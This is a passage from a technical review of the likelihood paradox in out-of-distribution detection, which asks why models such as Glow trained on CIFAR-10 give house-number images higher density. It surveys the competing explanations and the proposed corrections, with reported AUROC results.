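| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model was trained without house numbers, yet it assigned them an average log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about $10^{994}$ times higher. The whole distribution of scores shifts, so a few odd images do not explain the higher average. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair of datasets.

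PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way. The effect also appeared with a Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have prevented the effect, since house numbers had the higher density throughout training. The effect is not symmetric, because a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

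Researchers still dispute why likelihood scores can rank anomalies as normal. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists proposed explanations, including the difference between density and probability, model errors, and the influence of low-level image features.

### Lower variance around a similar mean

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked at the two terms of the flow's log-density. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 photographs, which is the right order, but the volume term was higher for house numbers by a much larger margin. When the researchers trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, house numbers still got the higher overall density.

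For that version they could predict the direction of the gap. They expanded the log-density to second order around a point $x_0$ and assumed that the anomalies, with distribution $q$, and the normal data, with distribution $p^*$, both have mean $x_0$. The first-order terms then vanish, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

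where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices and $\nabla^2$ measures curvature. If the log-density curves downwards from $x_0$, data with less variance stay closer to the peak and get a higher average.

Adding up the variances of all the pixels in each colour channel gives 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume Glow, the formula becomes

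$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian and the $\alpha_c$ depend on the network's weights. Because the $\alpha_c$ appear only as squares, no choice of weights can make the expression negative. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and less variance.

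They checked this by greying images, which moves every pixel value towards the middle of its range. Density rose for both datasets. Images of a single colour got the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

But the expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, and most photographs are far from the average image. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the expansion amounts to treating the whole model as one Gaussian.

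An experiment with noise suggests that variance isn't the main cause in an ordinary Glow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from well below chance to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise adds 0.0001 to the variance of each value. The variance of the house numbers is about 0.011 per value lower than that of CIFAR-10, so the noise reversed the ranking while closing only about 1% of the gap.

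### High density without much probability

The probability of a region is its average density multiplied by its volume, so in high dimensions, very few samples may fall where the density is highest. For example, a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each has its highest density at the origin. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

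Almost every sample therefore lies in a thin shell. The log-density falls by half the squared distance from the origin, so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample. But the chance of drawing a sample within half the shell's radius of the origin is less than one in $10^{400}$, because that region has so little volume.

The shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average. An input $x$ belongs to it if $|-\log p(x) - H| \le \epsilon$, where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$. Images of house numbers might have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs and still never appear among them, because the region they occupy has so little volume. A detector would then also have to flag unusually high densities, as typicality tests do.

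The shell picture does not fit Glow's latent space. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so they were slightly further from the origin, whereas the shell picture would place them nearer. The typical set could still matter in pixel space.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question why a detector should prefer the typical set. They consider a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads, so it excludes the all-heads sequence. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence produces a set that is the same size but more probable. The typical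 set is small and holds nearly all the probability, but those properties therefore can't justify choosing it over the altered set.

Most people would still suspect the coin after 100 heads because they can imagine a two-headed coin, which is an assumption about what an anomaly could be.

Real photographs also seem to lack a single typical density. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a density model on ImageNet using a method inspired by diffusion models. They report that an image's probability varies substantially with its content rather than concentrating around one value. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a related model whose log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images have two peaks. The second, at much higher values, comes from greyscale pictures. These are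 also normal ImageNet images, so a detector that flagged unusually high densities could raise false alarms on them.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kim and Yoon's noise barely changes how a house number looks, but it makes smooth areas less predictable. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a reason why this affects a flow so much. They inspected the shifts and stretches inside RealNVP, an earlier flow whose coupling layers often split an image in a checkerboard pattern. A layer that does this can predict half the pixels from their immediate neighbours.

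A RealNVP trained on clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothing, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in any image. Its layers stretched the prediction errors most in patches of uniform colour. If the typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a layer can stretch it ten times as much without producing an improbable code, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the log-likelihood for that pixel. House numbers have large smooth areas, so this increase occurs more often in them than in photographs of animals and vehicles.

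This also explains the noise experiment. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is unpredictable, so it limits how precisely any layer can predict a pixel. The stretching a flow applies in smooth areas then magnifies this noise, which makes the resulting codes improbable.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested their account by changing the architecture. They used horizontal masks, which make a layer predict one half of the image from the other. In a model trained on clothing, the first layer did this poorly, but the second and third reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. The model could not have inferred the missing half of a digit from the visible half alone. The first layer had encoded information about one half into the other, and the later layers had learned to decode it.

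They then used a mask that forces such information through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. With this mask, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average density than digits. Adding a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers to the prediction networks worked even better. But when celebrity faces were the normal data, house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces under both changes. Local prediction is clearly a large part of the problem in these flows, but removing the easiest routes to it doesn't fully solve the problem.

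PixelCNN has no coupling layers, so passing information between them can't explain its failure. But it predicts each value from earlier ones, many of them nearby, so smooth areas should help it in much the same way.

### Divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe the effect without reference to any architecture. If anomalies come from a distribution $Q$ with density $q$, you can write $\log p(x)$ as $\log q(x) - \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ and take the average over $Q$:

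$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

$P_\theta$ is the trained model and $p$ its density. The divergence measures how badly the model fits the anomalies, and a detector would ideally respond only to that. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied and unpredictable the anomalies are among themselves, whatever the model. The same formula holds for the normal data, with distribution $P$. Anomalies get the higher average whenever

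$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) < \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(P)$$

This can happen even if the model is perfect and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is 0.

A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, while one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389, or 0.33 bits more. If each model fits its own data about equally well, house numbers have roughly 1.4 bits per dimension less entropy than CIFAR-10. This difference outweighs the extra 0.33 bits, so the CIFAR-10 model assigns higher likelihoods on average to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood ratios compare two models on the same input, so the entropy cancels out of the average.

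A small bias towards anomalies in each dimension can make likelihood scoring fail almost completely in high dimensions. For example, suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. In one dimension, the anomalies' log-likelihood under the true density of the normal data is 0.375 nats higher on average, and scoring by that density gives an AUROC of about 0.30. In 3,072 independent dimensions, the average difference grows to 1,152 nats, while the variance of the difference between two scores is 1,632. Chebyshev's inequality, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use to extend results about averages to individual inputs, then shows that an anomaly has a higher likelihood than a normal input in at least 99.8% of comparisons, so the AUROC is practically zero even with a perfect model.

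Kim and colleagues tested the role of dimension by representing images as roughly independent components and keeping only some of them. With CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, as normal data, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Both results moved towards chance, as the entropy account predicts, though dropping components also discards information that might distinguish the datasets.

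Inversion is rare in tables of measurements, which usually have fewer than 100 columns. Across 47 such datasets, a simple flow averaged an AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 detectors. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors did too. Kim and colleagues selected each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these datasets, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic. They attribute the good results to weaker correlations between columns, which make a flow rely less on local prediction.

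The entropy formula does not explain why real images have the entropies they do, and nobody can measure those entropies directly in thousands of dimensions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also identify a case their explanation can't cover. If the process behind CIFAR-10 could never produce an image of a house number, a perfect model would give such images a density of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it.

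### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density as a measure of normality on more basic grounds. An anomaly should remain an anomaly whatever units or encoding you use to record it. Density doesn't have this property. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

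so density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose a machine makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 cm, and the edge length $x$ has density $2x$. An edge of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and an edge of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so small cubes look anomalous. Recording the same cubes by volume, $x^3$, divides the density by the derivative, $3x^2$. The new density is $2/(3x)$, which is about 0.74 for the large cube and 6.7 for the small one, so large cubes now look anomalous. If the cubes are recorded by the area of a face, $x^2$, they all have density 1.

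A detector that flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest probability density flags cubes with edges below 0.22 cm in the first case and above 0.97 cm in the second. When the cubes are measured by face area, it has no basis for choosing any of them. The cubes are the same in all three cases, and each density is exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution. A typicality test fails in the same way because it also depends only on density.

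Ordinary image formats can have a large effect on likelihood scores. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, and raising each value to the power 2.2 roughly recovers the physical amount of light. That conversion raises the log-density of a dark image with values of 0.1 relative to a bright one with values of 0.8 by 2.5 nats per value. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 7,700 nats, more than three times the log-density gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10.

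Le Lan and Dinh also construct an example in pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a range of values. White pixels are much rarer but fall within a tiny range of values, so their density is about as high as that of the black ones. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density model flags a dark grey that is hard to tell from the black.

The argument shows that a density-based detector depends on its coordinates reflecting what counts as an anomaly, and raw pixels were not chosen for that purpose. Density may still work in other coordinates. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, report that likelihood performs on a par with leading methods when the coordinates are the features of a pretrained network.

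### Errors in the estimated density

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to errors in the model. They argue that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however long you sampled from it. The true density of house numbers is then zero, and a change of coordinates can't raise it, because that only divides the density by a finite stretch or squeeze. A model that gives house numbers a high density has therefore estimated it wrongly.

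A model can rank anomalies as more normal than normal inputs even when its average log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is close to optimal. Suppose there are a million possible normal inputs, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible anomalies. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the normal inputs to the anomalies, spread evenly, gives each anomaly a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each normal input $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every anomaly then ranks as more normal than every normal input, but the average log-likelihood of the normal data falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are normal.

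The same reasoning can apply to a gap of 3,300 bits, which is a factor of 2.1 in density for each of the 3,072 values. If house numbers filled a region 2.2 times narrower in every direction than the region of CIFAR-10 photographs, the model could give them the observed density while assigning them less than a trillionth of its probability. This would explain why a flow that assigns house numbers such high likelihoods never seems to generate one.

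Maximum-likelihood training can do almost nothing to correct such an error. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density and any finite set of anomalies, there is another model that gives the training data exactly the same density and the anomalies a density as high as you like. Both models have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which one you get. The architecture is still capable of the right answer, because flows that Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained to lower the density of a second dataset separated it from the first.

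Part of the error may come from fitting a distribution whose shape doesn't match the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting single Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly unusual in the data. Kamoi and Kobayashi found something similar in flows trained on two separate clusters in a plane. With a single Gaussian as the latent distribution, points in the gap between the clusters had an average log-density of −4.87, compared with −3.25 for the normal data. With two Gaussians, those points averaged −40.11.

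The mismatch only partly explains why anomalous images get high densities. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on only one kind of clothing, for which a single Gaussian should be adequate, and the models still gave digits high densities.

Some evidence conflicts with the idea that poor estimation is the cause, since better models should then presumably make better detectors. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly detect anomalies better than fully trained ones. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and found that detection improved steadily as they worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix. They also found that a diffusion transformer, a far more capable generator than these flows, could fail badly at detection.

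Zhang and colleagues' explanation is consistent with such results, because a model can fit normal data better without estimating density better elsewhere. The researchers produced one such result by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and celebrity faces as anomalies. The true density gave an AUROC of 0.96, while a second, half-trained Glow gave 0.98 despite fitting the data less well. A perfect model is guaranteed to be the best detector only if anomalies have zero density under the true distribution, and here the faces had positive density.

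The dispute is therefore about whether anomalies have exactly zero density under the true distribution, which Zhang and colleagues admit cannot be tested. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that they do, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the camera would give every possible image a positive density. A change of coordinates can reorder positive densities, however small they are.

Even with a perfect density estimate, a detector would still need assumptions about anomalies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for practically any score computed from the true density, there are anomalies that the score detects no better than chance. In their example, the normal data form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane. Moving every point to the diagonal line through the centre, while keeping its distance from the centre, produces data that look nothing like the cloud. But the distribution of densities is exactly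 the same as before, so a detector that uses only the density gets an AUROC of 0.5.

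## Corrections to the likelihood score

Most proposed corrections compare the log-likelihood with a second number, such as the size of a compressed file or the output of another model, and this comparison builds in an assumption about anomalies.

### Comparing with a model of the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this problem in genetic data. They trained an LSTM on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and treated 60 classes discovered after 2016 as anomalies. The log-likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626 and depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C. A similar problem arose with pictures of clothing, whose log-likelihood rose with the number of black background pixels (correlation 0.85). Handwritten digits are mostly black, so the model scored them as very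 normal.

Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and an independent content part $x_S$, so that $\log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S)$. To isolate the content, they train a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the normal data. The damage replaces letters or pixels at random, usually at a rate of 10% to 20%, which ruins the content but roughly preserves the background statistics. The score is

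$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model, and low values mark anomalies. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

The AUROC rose to 0.755 on the bacteria, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. It rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. The method requires a second training run and twice the computation for each input. The best amount of corruption to apply to the training data also varies, and Ren and colleagues chose it using other anomalies. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce their clothing result with the published code.

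### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the simplicity of the image as a whole. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the log-likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across a dozen image collections, the log-likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with the size of the losslessly compressed file at −0.90 to −0.96.

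Their score subtracts that size:

$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image and $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits divided by $d$. A higher score indicates a more anomalous image. A compressor implicitly assigns high probability to whatever it can store in a short file, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model that needs no training.

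Suppose, for example, that a photograph and an image of a house number have the average densities that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. If the photograph compresses to 1,650 bytes and the house number to 1,000 (hypothetical sizes), they take 4.30 and 2.60 bits for each of their 3,072 values.

| Image | Bits per dimension from the flow | Compressed size per value | $S$ |
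|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.46 | 4.30 | −0.84 |
| House number | 2.39 | 2.60 | −0.21 |

The house number looks more normal than the photograph by likelihood alone. The corrected score reverses this order, because the flow needs 0.84 fewer bits per value than the compressor for the photograph and only 0.21 fewer for the house number. A threshold of zero, one of the options that Serrà and colleagues suggest, would still miss the house number, because the flow needs fewer bits than the compressor for both images. An engineer would have to set the threshold from the scores of normal images.

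With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.001 to 1.000 for digits. A smaller Glow reached only 0.765 on house numbers. The correction adds one file compression and has no settings to tune, but the AUROC depends heavily on the compressor. For digits against clothing, it was 0.997 with the modern format FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

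### Disagreement between models

If the high densities come from estimation errors, as Zhang and colleagues argue, separately trained models might make different errors. Choi, Jang and Alemi used this idea in 2018 in a score they call WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are computed over an ensemble, often of five models, and low scores indicate anomalies. With five models, training and scoring take about five times as much computation as with one.

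Small disagreements between the models can change the ranking. The log-likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats. The variance term can reverse it if the models agree on photographs and their log-likelihoods for house numbers have a standard deviation of about 48 nats, which is only about 1% of the log-likelihood. The formula also combines a mean with a variance, which has squared units, so its ranking can depend on the unit. Switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

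The results vary accordingly. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, Choi and colleagues reported AUROCs of 1.000 for house numbers and 0.997 for celebrity faces. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.943 and 0.545 for the same comparisons with five VAEs. With clothing as normal data and digits as anomalies, Choi and colleagues reported 0.766, while Ren and colleagues got 0.221 with five PixelCNN-type models. Models with the same architecture can share its bias towards smooth images, in which case they all give the same wrong result.

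### Retraining for a single input

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, applies to VAEs. It freezes the decoder and adjusts the encoder to suit one test input. The score is the resulting improvement in the lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\phi'} \mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \phi') - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \phi)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the bound, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the decoder's and encoder's weights after ordinary training. The encoder has already learned good codes for normal data, so retraining it should improve the bound for such data only slightly. The bound for an anomaly should improve more, even if it started high.

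In tests by Li and colleagues, likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.249 to 0.855 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it reached only 0.349. The method is also slow because it optimises a network afresh for every input, much as AnoGAN searches for a new code each time.

### Unusual likelihoods instead of low ones

A typicality test flags inputs whose log-likelihoods are unusually high or low. For a single input, the simplest score is $|\log p(x) - \bar{\ell}|$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-likelihood of the training data. This score takes almost no extra computation. With Serrà and colleagues' Glow model, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458. The faces had log-likelihoods fairly close to the CIFAR-10 average, so the test ranked unusually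 plain or busy CIFAR-10 photographs as more anomalous than the faces.

The batch version, from a second 2019 paper by Nalisnick and others, averages over $M$ inputs and flags the batch if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon$$

where $\hat{H}$ is an estimate of the model's entropy. Averages vary less than single values. If anomalies have log-likelihoods one standard deviation above the normal average, a batch of 25 anomalies lies five standard errors away. But one such anomaly among 24 normal inputs moves the average by only 0.2 standard errors. The batch test can reveal a change that affects every input, such as a faulty camera, and is nearly useless for finding one bad part on a production line.

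Density of states estimation extends the idea to several statistics. It computes them from the trained model for each normal input, fits a simple density to them, and flags inputs whose statistics have low density. For a flow, the statistics can include the latent term and the volume term as well as their sum, so two inputs with the same log-likelihood can get different scores if their terms differ. Kim and Yoon tested a score of this kind, using a mixture of Gaussians fitted to several statistics. For anomalies among CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.892 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.635 to 0.405 for faces.

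### Keeping the likelihoods inside the model

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a vector $L(x)$ of likelihoods from many nodes of a probabilistic circuit, whereas the usual score keeps only the likelihood at the top node. A probabilistic circuit is a network that builds a distribution from simple one-variable distributions by mixing and multiplying them. Every internal node is itself a distribution over some of the variables.

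A toy example shows that the top value can stay the same when a fault occurs. Suppose two independent yes-or-no variables, A and B, are each "yes" 80% of the time in normal data. Each variable's likelihood then averages $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and the joint likelihood averages 0.68², or 0.4624. If a fault makes A always "yes" and B "yes" 63% of the time, the separate averages change to 0.8 and 0.578, which reveals the fault, but the joint average is still 0.4624.

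The test statistic is the distance between the average vector of a batch of $T$ inputs and the average that the circuit predicts, $\|\hat{\mu}_Q - \mu_P\|$. The circuit's structure permits an exact calculation of $\mu_P$ and of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$, so the threshold needs no held-out normal data:

$$\tau_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)}{T} + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}}$$

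Here $\alpha$ is the intended false-alarm rate and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a standard Gaussian. This calculation can take a lot of compute for a large circuit but happens only once.

On five collections of tabular data, with $\alpha$ set to 5%, the method detected 71.6% of anomalous batches of ten. The top likelihood alone detected 27.6% and a typicality test 35.2%. For single inputs, the method detected 4.0%, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. Large batches also expose small errors in the model of the normal data, which cause false alarms. With 1,000 inputs per batch, the method raised false alarms on 17.8% of normal batches and the typicality test on 75.3%. On full-size MNIST digits, the method's false alarm rate was 82.3%.

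Bhumika K and colleagues can also trace an alarm to the variables that caused it. When a circuit that had learned the digit 0 received images of 8s, the nodes that differed most covered the middle of the image, where an 8 has an extra stroke. So far the method handles only discrete variables.

### High density near a thin surface

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) take up the idea that a flow can give images of house numbers a high density but almost no probability, because the region they occupy has so little volume. The paper pictures the density there as a tall, extremely thin ridge.

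Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The one for normal data is a pancake, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The one for anomalies is a needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The needle has only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The volume around each centre is proportional to

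$$\varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}$$

where LID, the local intrinsic dimension, is the number of directions in which the data spread out from that point. It is 2 for the pancake and 1 for the needle. The density at the needle's centre is higher whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $\sigma\delta$.

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the needle has a hundred-millionth of the pancake's volume and a millionth of its probability. Its density is therefore 100 times as high, yet only one sample in a million comes from it.

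This also explains why the reversal mostly affects simple anomalies. If a model gave high density to a surface of higher dimension than the normal data, the volume there would be large, so the model would often generate such images. The geometry does not explain why the ridge forms where house numbers are. Kamkari and colleagues point to the local pixel prediction that Kirichenko and colleagues found in flows as the reason.

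Their detector checks both quantities:

1. If the log-likelihood is below one threshold, flag the input.
2. If the log-likelihood is high but the local intrinsic dimension is below a second threshold, flag it too.
3. Otherwise, accept it.

For a flow, the dimension is estimated from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent codes to images. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when the code moves in different directions, and the number that are not close to zero is the estimated dimension. In a diffusion model, the denoising directions at slightly noisy copies of an image point towards the surface, at right angles to it. Subtracting the number of independent directions from $d$ gives the dimension of the surface. The cutoff for "close to zero" is set using the normal data. For a small colour image, the diffusion estimate needs more than 3,072 evaluations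 of the network, so it takes far more computation than compressing a file.

With flows, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and from 0.073 to 0.951 for digits against clothing, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 for faces against CIFAR-10. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires labelled anomalies. Choosing thresholds this way also guarantees that the detector never does worse than plain likelihood, because the thresholds can be set to ignore the dimension. The dimension estimates are also uncertain, and for diffusion models they differ greatly from those of established estimators, though the detector uses only their order.

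### Adding more noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon found that a little noise reverses the ranking of house numbers, but a detector can use this only if it has a way to choose which images to add noise to. Their method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), adds more noise to images that are less similar to the normal training data. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features, and $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between the test image's features and those of any normal training image. SPEM adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.4, and scores the noisy image with an ordinary flow. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the standard deviation is 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.12 for one with a similarity of 0.70.

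The AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten dataset pairs. It rose from 0.026 to 0.992 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and from 0.635 to 0.983 for faces. But the similarity $\lambda$, used directly as the score without any flow, did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. Giving the flow only the noise, without the image, also worked about as well. The only information the flow then has is the noise level, which encodes $\lambda$.

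Kim and Yoon acknowledged that SPEM doesn't beat the similarity score, and tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less reliable. With house numbers as the normal data, they drew artificial similarities with an AUROC of about 0.76 and used them to set the noise. SPEM reached 0.78 to 0.82, better than the similarities alone, so the flow did contribute. But the plain likelihood had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs of datasets, so adding noise based on a poor similarity measure made detection much worse.

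SPEM is good evidence that entropy controls a flow's ranking. As a detector, it owes its results to the pretrained network.

### Tables rarely need a correction

On the 47 tabular datasets of Kim and colleagues, plain flow likelihood also beat a typicality test on every overall measure.

To decide whether a low AUROC reflects the likelihood paradox or just a hard dataset, Kim and colleagues compare the flow with 13 other detectors. They count a case as paradoxical if most of the others beat the flow and even the smallest of their leads is wide. No dataset met both conditions. The definition is lenient toward the flow, because one detector that barely beats it rules out a paradox. The conclusion still holds under a stricter definition, since the largest lead any detector had over the flow on any dataset was 0.166.

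They also link the result to intrinsic dimension, which is at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four standard image collections, but 39% to 81% of the number of columns for four of the tables. The thin ridges that Kamkari and colleagues describe require many directions in which the data hardly vary, and such tables have few.

### Corrections that fit a few dataset pairs

The best-known failures of likelihood occur on two dataset pairs, house numbers against CIFAR-10 and digits against clothing, and most corrections aim to fix them. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that some corrections "overfit" to these pairs. Swapping the two datasets in a pair is a simple check, because plain likelihood already works well in that direction. Three groups re-ran the background ratio and the file-size correction with their own models. Kamkari and colleagues used a flow, Li and colleagues used a VAE,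 and Kim and Yoon used a residual flow, which has no coupling layers. Each cell gives the AUROC for plain likelihood, the background ratio and the file-size correction, in that order.

| Normal data / anomalies | Flow | VAE | Residual flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.06, 0.30, 0.84 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.76 | 0.03, 0.85, 0.79 |
| Clothing / digits | 0.07, 0.67, 0.94 | 0.24, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.97, 0.88 |
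| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.99, 0.30, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.99 |
| Digits / clothing | 1.00, 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.09, 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.39, 0.40, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.70, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.63 |

Both corrections help on the two famous pairs. On the swapped pairs, neither beats plain likelihood, and the drop in performance ranges from negligible to severe. A complex anomaly is easy to detect because its likelihood is low, and subtracting a term for complexity removes some of that evidence. Replacing the plain score with either correction therefore assumes that anomalies will be simpler than the normal data.

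The tuning in the original work favoured its method. Ren and colleagues never tuned on the test anomalies, but to detect house numbers they chose settings using greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 images, which get misleadingly high likelihoods just as house numbers do. Their experiment on bacteria is a fairer test because the tuning and test classes differ only in when scientists discovered them, and the gain there was much smaller.

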